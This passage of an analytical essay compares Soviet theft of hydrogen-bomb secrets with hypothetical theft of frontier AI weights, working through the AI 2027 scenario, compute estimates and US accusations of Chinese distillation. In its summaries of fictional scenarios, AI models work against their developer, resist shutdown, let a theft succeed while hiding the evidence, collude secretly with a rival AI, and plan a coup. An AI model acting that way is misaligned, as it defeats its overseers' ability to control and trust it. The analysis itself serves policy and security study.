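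Goncharov, who joined the Soviet project in 1952 and worked on the 1955 bomb, thinks the clue was already in Fuchs's report and that Soviet physicists returned to it in 1954, after an American test of about 15 megatons, almost forty times as powerful as the Layer Cake. Gorelik objects that there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed this difference in power. But Kurchatov and colleagues mention that a Soviet physicist had estimated Mike's yield at 17 megatons, apparently while preparing for the 1954 fallout study. So at least one person probably knew that the Americans had something far more powerful. This knowledge alone could have encouraged Soviet physicists to look for a better design, but the estimate doesn't show that anyone reread Fuchs's report.

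Gorelik thinks Sakharov worked out the idea himself. In January 1949 Sakharov had suggested compressing the Layer Cake with an additional atomic bomb, but he did not know how to compress it evenly. Radiation trapped in a casing solved that problem. Sakharov's colleague Yuri Romanov remembered him calling the theorists together in the spring of 1954 to explain how well heavy walls would reflect radiation. Gorelik suspects that Zeldovich then recognised the idea from Fuchs's report and added some details from it without telling Sakharov, who had never been allowed to read it. This would explain why Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that several people seemed to have had the idea at once.

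The first Soviet sketch supports this account. According to Wellerstein and Geist, it shows a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and a Layer Cake at the other, whereas the earliest American designs had a cylinder of fuel. The Soviets seem to have arrived at the two-stage bomb by trying to compress the Layer Cake, their own design, more strongly. Bethe thought in 1952 that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they repeated the American discovery, but Sakharov and Ginzburg had already independently come up with two of Teller's other ideas.

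Khariton also insisted that the hydrogen bomb was Soviet work. He and two colleagues replied to a Russian translation of the Bulletin article in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). He was hardly neutral, but he did admit that the first atomic bomb was a copy. Soviet scientists most likely developed the hydrogen bomb independently, though Fuchs's report may have helped somewhat once Sakharov had seen how to use radiation.

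### A higher priority for the programme

Fuchs's report probably helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb most by alarming Soviet leaders into setting up Tamm's team in 1948. Without the report, they might have waited until Truman's announcement of 31 January 1950. The Special Committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of it, and on 26 February the government ordered work on both the Layer Cake and the Tube, according to *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996). If Soviet leaders would otherwise have waited for the announcement, the report brought Sakharov's work forward by about a year and a half.

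The time saved on the 1953 test may have been smaller. The Layer Cake needed highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet diffusion plant did not produce until 1951, so a team that started in 1950 might have caught up while waiting for materials. When Truman would have made his announcement without Soviet spying is also uncertain, because he was responding to the Soviet atomic test, which would probably have come later.

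Espionage raised the priority of the American programme too. Fuchs's confession became public a few days after Truman's announcement, and newspapers reported that he might have given away the hydrogen bomb. Six weeks later Truman ordered an all-out effort, partly because of the Fuchs case. The Americans were rushing to build the classical Super before the Soviets could, but within months American calculations showed that it would not work.

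## The theft of Agent-2 in the AI 2027 scenario

Unlike Fuchs's reports on the hydrogen bomb, a stolen AI model would already work. The best-known account of such a theft is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario in which an American company builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027 and China steals one of its models along the way.

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors drew on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Millions have read the scenario, including Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors meant it as a forecast concrete enough to check against events. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that each specific claim makes a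 story less likely to come true as written. The theft is therefore best read as a worked example.

Its date has also moved. When the story came out, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since revised them in both directions:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Later data raised this to about 75%.
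- In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By automated coding he means that a leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI coding tools.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario places a similar milestone in March 2027, a month after the theft, so by this measure events are running a few months behind it.

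### China's position before the theft

The story's leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The Chinese government starts merging its AI companies into one project around DeepCent and sends most new chips to a guarded zone at a nuclear power station. At first the project controls about half of China's compute, or 6% of the world's.

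In its August update, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, says it thinks 12% is still a reasonable figure and puts the real gap at about seven months. But it has seen no sign that China has merged its AI companies. Without a merger, a Chinese company that stole a model would have fewer chips to run it on than DeepCent has in the scenario.

OpenBrain's advantage grows because it uses its own models for AI research. With Agent-1, in early 2026, it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The authors call this a progress multiplier of 1.5. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the story, and the other half comes from extra compute, which the models do not yet speed up. Roughly, then:

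overall speed = ½ × multiplier + ½

Agent-1 makes overall progress about 25% faster. Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027 with a multiplier of 3, doubles it.

### Stealing now or waiting

Chinese spies regularly pick up OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but the model weights are much harder to steal. OpenBrain has raised the weights' protection to SL3 on a five-step security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level should keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but not a determined state. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable to steal.

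*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the story's security supplement, gives DeepCent's own models an algorithmic progress multiplier of 1.15 in December 2025 and 1.5 a year later, so by the end of 2026 China would have built something as useful as the early Agent-1. If China stole Agent-1 in mid-2026, when its own multiplier is about 1.3, and did not improve the stolen model, it would at first gain 0.2 months of algorithmic progress per month. That gain would shrink to zero by December as its own models caught up, for a total of little more than half a month. Stealing Agent-2 instead would give China a multiplier of 3 rather than 1.5, a gain of a month and a half every month, if it could use the model as well as OpenBrain does.

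By these numbers, a thief gains a lot by waiting, provided the theft still succeeds. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, because it waited too long and had not put its spies in the right places. It has plenty of stolen algorithmic secrets, but it can do little with them without a large AI project of its own.

### February 2027

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, but about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and several of them are spying for China. When China's leaders understand how capable the model is, they order the theft, which combines hacking with help from insiders. A monitoring system that runs on Agent-1 flags an unusual data transfer. OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft, which was clearly the work of a state.

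Such quick detection is one of the scenario's more optimistic assumptions. Dean polled ten participants in a security workshop, who on average gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month. In an earlier poll, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. Both polls are small, and people who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most people do.

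The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute into the guarded zone and cut it off from outside networks. They become more effective later, as American models get better at hacking. Dean projects that they slow DeepCent's research by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December. Some of this sabotage would probably have happened without the theft, but the theft makes it more aggressive, which offsets part of China's gain.

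The US government also increases its control over OpenBrain. Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team, and in May the government demands security clearances for everyone who works on its models. Some foreigners, people with suspect politics and AI safety sympathisers lose their access or their jobs. By August the government is wiretapping employees, and it catches the last Chinese spy.

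### A smaller lead and a larger gap

DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well on its mix of chips, and Agent-2 helps with the work. The table shows Dean's multipliers for both companies. The theft falls between the second and third rows.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 88% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
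| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The theft improves DeepCent's position relative to OpenBrain only slightly, and the effect is gone by August. OpenBrain has Agent-3 from March, while DeepCent has to train its own successor to Agent-2 with far less compute. In August OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, compared with 10% for all of China, and *AI 2027* gives this gap as the main reason for DeepCent's slower pace.

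OpenBrain's lead shrinks from six months to two. In August, DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, it would have got there in December, so it saved about four months. The merger of China's AI companies and the spies, who later supplied the design of Agent-3, account for some of that gain. But without Agent-2, DeepCent would probably have fallen more than six months behind, in which case the theft saved it more time.

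But OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so it makes roughly three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two months. Its six-month lead in 2026, at a multiplier of 1.5 to 2, was worth a year of progress at most. The amount of research separating the two companies therefore about triples, even though the lead shrinks by two thirds.

### DeepCent in the two endings

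In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Evidence mounts that it is working against the company, and safety researchers want to stop using it. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China's leader offers large concessions in return for a joint pause, but the American president refuses. The two countries' AIs later make a secret deal, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

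In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to a weaker model that it can monitor, and loses its lead. In November the US government makes OpenBrain's main American competitors sell it most of their compute, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. The two companies' AIs are about equally capable in December, but the extra compute puts OpenBrain ahead again by February 2028, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150. DeepCent's AI turns out to be misaligned too. It secretly betrays China in a deal with the American AI, and around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a coup that the AIs planned.

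China gets no lasting benefit from Agent-2 in either ending of *AI 2027*. The theft may matter most for its effect on the American committee's vote, since the committee would have found it easier to stop with a six-month lead. The vote was 6–4, so one changed vote would have produced a tie.

### The Manhattan Project's spy rate

Dean based his estimate of the number of spies inside OpenBrain partly on the Manhattan Project. He assumes that in 2024 China had compromised 0.5% of the staff with broad access to the company's secrets, or 5 people out of 1,000. He describes this as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees. He estimates that the rate doubles to 1% by the end of 2026, or 20 people out of 2,000.

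Dean does not list the spies or explain how he picked the 1,000, so only a rough check is possible. Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs certainly had broad access and Hall probably did. Greenglass was a machinist and Seborer a technician, so neither was likely among the project's 1,000 most important people. Adding McNutt and Koval, both linked to Oak Ridge, and the unidentified source on plutonium makes seven. The share is therefore between 0.2% (Fuchs and Hall only) and 0.7% (all seven), a range that includes 0.5%. There may be other spies, since historians identified Seborer only in 2019.

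The size of the group matters at least as much as the number of spies. By the official American estimate of 1950, roughly 150 people would know how to make the bomb, and Fuchs and Hall alone would be 1.3% of them.

One well-placed spy can be enough, so the more useful number is the chance that a group contains at least one. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of being a spy, then:

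chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Spy rate | Group of 200 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.7% | 75% | more than 99% |

With 1,000 people, OpenBrain almost certainly has a spy, and the exact rate of spies hardly matters. The rate matters a good deal by August 2027, when the company has cut access to 200 people. Dean's ten workshop participants estimated a 51% chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in a US government project, even with careful selection. This implies a rate of about 0.36%, which is also within the historical range.

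A bigger problem is that Fuchs and Hall offered their help to a wartime ally of the United States because of their political beliefs, whereas many of the spies in *AI 2027* are people whom China has coerced, for example through their families. The Manhattan Project can't show how often coercion would work, so 0.5% is only a reasonable placeholder.

### Whether China would steal only once

China never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4 in the story. Some readers found this naive, given that China already had spies in place and had succeeded once. They added that China could also copy later models by training on their answers (distillation). One author replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The scenario left it out because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much slower, and because China, only two or three months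 behind, had less to gain from one.

The point about China's smaller gain is weak, because those two months contain so much research, but the point about delay is better. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast outside connections, so copying Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. A thief that is two months behind and needs three months to copy a model ends up with one a month older than its own best model. A second theft is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the thief is behind.

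Another commentator, who had read the story before publication, thought China probably would have managed the theft, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more trial-and-error training and a thief might be able to compress the file. Dean's figures partly support this. In them, the leading model shrinks from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December, which would cut three months of copying to about six weeks. He also expects OpenBrain to reach SL5, the highest security level, by December, so China's best chance would come before then. Progress in the story is so fast that there would be time for only a few operations of this length.

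### Deep-1

A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), includes a second theft. It was produced through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with help from the *AI 2027* team. The scenario keeps the original dates but gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind, and it has Agent-4 resist being shut down.

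China again steals Agent-2 in early 2027, trains it further and calls it Deep-1. In October Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, expects the company to shut it down. It lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the evidence, so China gets Agent-4's weights without anyone in the United States knowing. DeepCent's staff assign Deep-1 to study the stolen model, and the two AIs secretly join forces. Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2. By early November the United States is behind China for the first time.

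China gains far more from this theft than from the first, partly because the Americans do not notice it and so neither tighten security nor retaliate. They also shut down their own Agent-4 that same month, after tests suggest it is misaligned. DeepCent freezes its copies as well, but by then Deep-2 has absorbed much of Agent-4's knowledge. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, too, DeepCent catches up only after OpenBrain gives up its best model. China does not overtake an American project running at full speed in either scenario. Once Washington sees that it has fallen behind, it moves most of OpenBrain's compute to a competitor with a more trustworthy model and tries to regain the lead.

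## What a rival could do with stolen weights

In the *AI 2027* scenario, DeepCent needs about a month to get its stolen model running well, whereas Soviet engineers needed four years to turn a stolen design into a bomb. A stolen model already works, and how useful it is depends on the thief's chips and on whether the thief can build something better before the model is out of date.

### A model to run, retrain and learn from

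To run the model, engineers need software that passes text through the weights in the right order. They can work out much of this from the file itself, because the sizes of its blocks of numbers show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Moving the model to a different kind of chip is more work. If the leader wrote its software for chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, a thief with Chinese chips would have to rewrite the parts that do the arithmetic, and its first version would probably run much slower than the chips allow.

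The thief can also train the model further, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Training the hypothetical trillion-weight model on another 20 billion tokens would take a thousandth of the arithmetic used for its original 20 trillion. This further training could teach the model about a particular weapon or factory, or undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Some of a developer's safeguards are programs separate from the weights that monitor users' requests and block accounts, and the thief would not run them.

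Distillation normally works from a model's answers alone, but it works better with the weights. An outsider usually sees only the finished answer, and the developer can limit how many questions the outsider asks. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow, read any reasoning the model writes before it answers, and record the probability it gave to every possible next token. A smaller model can learn more from those probabilities than from the single token the larger model picked. The thief might end up with a model that has much of the stolen one's ability but needs far fewer chips to run.

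Researchers have extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it questions, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A thief who wants a working copy still needs all the weights, because parts of a model do not run on their own.

### What the file leaves out

Stolen weights are the result of training and contain very little about how the developer trained the model. They don't include the training software, the data, or the tasks and automatic scoring that developers use for trial-and-error training. They also lack records of failed experiments, from which a rival could learn what not to try. A rival needs its own version of all this to train a successor.

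Developers guard this knowledge closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Companies have other reasons to keep their research private, but Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could gain from reading about its research, even without the weights.

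A serious thief might also have stolen some of this knowledge, since it is easier to take than the weights. China's AI companies already train good models, so they have their own data, software and experienced staff. What the weights file lacks would matter much more to a state that had never trained a large model.

A stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the leader keeps training its model. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-2 gets new weights every day.

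### Copies and experiments

Chips limit how much work a stolen model can do. Running a model with N weights takes about 2 × N operations per token, so:

copies at once = chips × useful operations per chip per second ÷ (2 × N × tokens per copy per second)

A copy means one stream of work, and many streams can share a single set of weights in memory. If each chip does 200 trillion useful operations a second and each copy of the trillion-weight model writes 50 tokens a second, each chip can support two copies. A rival with 100,000 chips can then run 200,000 copies, while a leader with six times as many chips can run 1.2 million.

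Some uses need only a small fraction of that. A few hundred copies of the model might be enough to look for flaws in one company's software, but serving a whole country's offices would take far more. A shortage of chips therefore does little to stop a thief from using a stolen model for hacking or other narrow jobs.

A rival that used copies of a stolen model for AI research would need a lot of compute, because the copies would have to test their ideas by training other models. A chip running the stolen model cannot train the next one at the same time. Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any human make algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

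METR's study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra AI labour has roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of compute, but that a shortage could slow progress later. A shortage would probably slow a thief sooner, because stealing a model immediately improves the rival's researchers but gives them no more chips for their experiments. Davidson also mentions that some better methods may emerge only in very large training runs, and a rival without enough chips for such runs could not discover them.

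### Chinese and American compute in late 2026

The United States has about six or seven times as much AI compute as China, according to recent estimates. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, starts from a ratio of about six. That ratio compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

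Chinese officials and scientists often use broader figures. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said China had 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States had 46% (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Those figures give the United States only 2.2 times China's capacity, but they seem to cover computing of every kind, so they are a poor guide to how many copies of a frontier model China could run.

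Unless China merged its AI companies, its national total would also overstate what any one of them could use to run a stolen model.

**Chinese chips.** Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has brought its plans forward, and the training version of its next chip is due three quarters early. But it admits that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. A model's chips have to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes, so slow memory leaves the processors idle. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that, as of November, no Chinese manufacturer was making this memory in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own without naming the supplier. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown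 AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* forecasts a large domestic share, but if the market is short of chips, 90% of it could still be a small number.

**Smuggled chips.** *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records the country that made a product, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan does, so most of these servers must travel through other countries. Those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The trade statistics point to at least $11 billion worth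 of these servers in 2026. The 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private data that outsiders cannot check, but large-scale smuggling seems hard to dispute.

**Rented chips.** Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The practice drew American attention after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau then announced a rule to restrict it, which took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to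 get a licence. Most exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need one too, unless the buyer is American.

The limit is low for training a frontier model but high for running one. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for the hypothetical one-terabyte model, so 760 could hold 47 copies, each serving many users. But a thief probably wouldn't put stolen weights in a foreign data centre, where the owner or American intelligence might find them. It would more likely rent foreign chips for ordinary work and keep its own chips for the stolen model.

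The November rule also removed the special export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it. The classification applied to lawful exports, so removing it makes little difference to spies.

Rhodium has projected how many times more compute the United States would have under two policies:

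| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent compute through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict limits on renting, smuggling and licensed sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In Rhodium's strict scenario, the ratio for 2027 doubles from 6 to 12. This implies that Washington could cut off about half of the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have. If China had stolen a model by then, strict enforcement would halve the number of copies it could run. By 2030, the output of Chinese factories matters more than American policy. Rhodium considers an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two most likely.

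### Chips and uranium ore

Groves overestimated American control of the world's uranium because he counted only the known deposits of good ore. Counting only China's licensed chips would be a similar mistake, because it would leave out the smuggled and rented ones.

China can also make up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them and using more electricity, as the Soviets made up for poor ore by using more of it. Huawei has presented a design for connecting a million processors.

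But the first Soviet production reactor could not have run at all on half its uranium, whereas a thief with half as many chips can still run half as many copies of the model. On the other hand, a few bombs gave the Soviet Union much of what it wanted, while a company racing to build the next model can always use more chips.

New chips are also harder to get than new ore. Finding and mining uranium mostly took labour and equipment, while making advanced chips and memory takes years of learning by doing. The Soviet plant for separating uranium also took years of such learning, despite the stolen plans. A chip shortage could therefore last longer than the Soviet uranium shortage, which ended within about three years.

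### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The rival starts six months behind the leader. It steals the leader's best model, which is 1.5 months old by the time the rival has it running well. The rival then improves on the stolen model at 60% of the leader's pace, so it needs ten months to make the progress the leader makes in six.

gain from the theft = 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 months of the leader's progress

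time saved = 4.5 ÷ 0.6 = 7.5 months

time until the gap is six months again = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 11.25 months

The rival reaches the stolen model's level, and every level after it, 7.5 months sooner than it would have without the theft. This gain is longer than the original lead because the rival would have needed 7.5 months to make the progress the leader made in 4.5.

The gap then widens by 0.4 months every month and returns to six months after 11.25 months. The theft still helps the rival at that point, because the gap would otherwise have grown to 10.5 months.

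Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Case | Gap is back to six months after | Time saved on later models |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 11.25 months | 7.5 months |
| The rival can run the model but not improve on it | 4.5 months | None |
| The model also speeds up the rival's research | 15 months | 10 months |
| The rival would have stayed six months behind anyway | 11.25 months | Falls from 4.5 months to none |

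A rival might be unable to improve on the stolen model if that model relied on methods or chips the rival did not have. It would then have to wait 7.5 months for its own models to catch up. It would have a better model to use in the meantime, but its later models would arrive no sooner than they would have without the theft.

In the third case, the stolen model raises the rival's pace by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8 of the leader's. The boost lasts 7.5 months, until the rival would have had an equally good model of its own. It adds 1.5 months of the leader's progress (7.5 × 0.2), bringing the total gain to 6 months. At its original pace, the rival would have needed 10 months to make that much progress (6 ÷ 0.6), so the theft saves it 10 months. *AI 2027* suggests that an early theft could speed up China's research by nearly half, but a rival with few chips for experiments might get a much smaller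 boost.

The basic example assumes that the rival would have kept falling further behind without the theft. It might instead have kept a steady distance by learning from published research and from the leader's public models. A rival with far fewer chips can still advance at the same pace if its supply grows as fast as the leader's. If the distance would have stayed steady, the theft puts the rival 4.5 months ahead of where it would have been, but this gain shrinks every month and is gone after 11.25 months.

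How much time stolen weights would save China depends partly on the new export rule. CNBC reported in November 2026 that tighter access to Nvidia chips, along with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). If the gap widens, stolen weights will save China more time than they would have while it was steady.

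A rival could also steal repeatedly. Using the numbers from the basic example, with one theft a year, the gap would grow from 1.5 months to 6.3 months before each new theft and average 3.9 months. With a theft every six months, the gap would peak at 3.9 months and average 2.7. The rival would stay close as long as the thefts continued, but always at least 1.5 months behind. Each attempt would also give the leader another chance to notice and improve its security.

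### How much difference six months makes

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It counts length in hours of skilled human work. On its mostly software tasks, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found. At that rate, a six-month lead means:

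ratio of task lengths = 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

With a six-month lead, the leader's model can do tasks about three times as long as the rival's. The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a model six months behind would manage about 8.5 hours, roughly one working day. A stolen model 1.5 months old would manage about 20 hours. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and at nine months the leader's model could do tasks more than five times as long as the rival's.

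The threefold difference does not depend much on how METR does its statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. That keeps the ratio for six months between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons in hours are much less certain. They could be 2.3 times shorter or longer if METR's estimates of how long people need for its tasks are all too high or all too low.

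A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, and models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to research next takes similar judgement, so a rival that stole a model to speed up its own AI research could gain less than the time horizon suggests.

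## Copying of American AI up to 2026: distillation and trade-secret theft

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier AI model. The known copying of American AI has been more limited. Chinese companies have trained their models on the answers of American ones, and a former Google engineer took confidential files about Google's computing systems.

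A theft of weights could still have happened in secret. Hall's spying stayed hidden from the public for decades, and Seborer's until 2019. A company might not notice that its weights had been copied, and a government that did notice might keep quiet to protect its sources. If the thief used the model only for hacking or research, the theft would leave no trace in the models that Chinese companies release. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says China may well have very good AI that it keeps private.

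In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using distillation to copy American AI on an industrial scale. He argued that the resulting models lacked the full abilities of the originals and might not keep up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Some reports make distillation sound like theft of weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), for example, described the entities as breaking into American networks to extract frontier models.

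In 2024 the Justice Department indicted the engineer Linwei Ding for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios recounted. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The closest Soviet parallel is McNutt's plans of the Oak Ridge plant, which described a factory rather than a bomb. Ding's files could help a company build a better data centre, but the company would still need the chips and a model to train.

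### The advisory of September 2026

Complaints about distillation go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface for software developers, according to Just Security. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 competed with OpenAI's best models and had apparently cost far less to train. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*).

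The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026 by the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The models are versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's AI company.

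| Chinese company | Model or skill it wanted to improve | American models it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3 | Four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of GPT, and Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3, and 16 others |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Several versions of Claude, and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Several versions of Claude and Gemini |
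| StepFun | Step 4 | Several versions of Claude and GPT, up to GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI | Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

According to the agencies, the companies got around American restrictions by using "transfer stations", a grey market of middlemen who resell access and hide where requests come from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new version of Anthropic's Claude within 24 hours of its release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). DeepSeek asked models to write out their reasoning because worked solutions, unlike bare answers, teach a model a method.

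Chinese companies almost certainly distilled American models on a large scale. The agencies also claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' AI development and not just a supplement, but they infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence. A large model trains on trillions of tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would be 0.5% of the training data for a model trained on 20 trillion.

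Distillation may have been important even if its share was small, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's ability to another model. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the Chinese companies can do.

The agencies also write that distillation makes development times "significantly shorter". This claim matters most for catching up, but they state it in their summary without a figure.

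### Models that came out after R1

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least four of them came out too late to have been used for R1 or even its later update. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the update in May, as the blogger thezvi noted in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. Claude Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August 2025, according to Metehan (2026), in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, and the research group Epoch AI dates Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 September. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also came out after the May update.

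Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a smaller GPT model existed when R1 first appeared. None was a reasoning model like R1. OpenAI's o1, the obvious reasoning model to copy, is not on the list.

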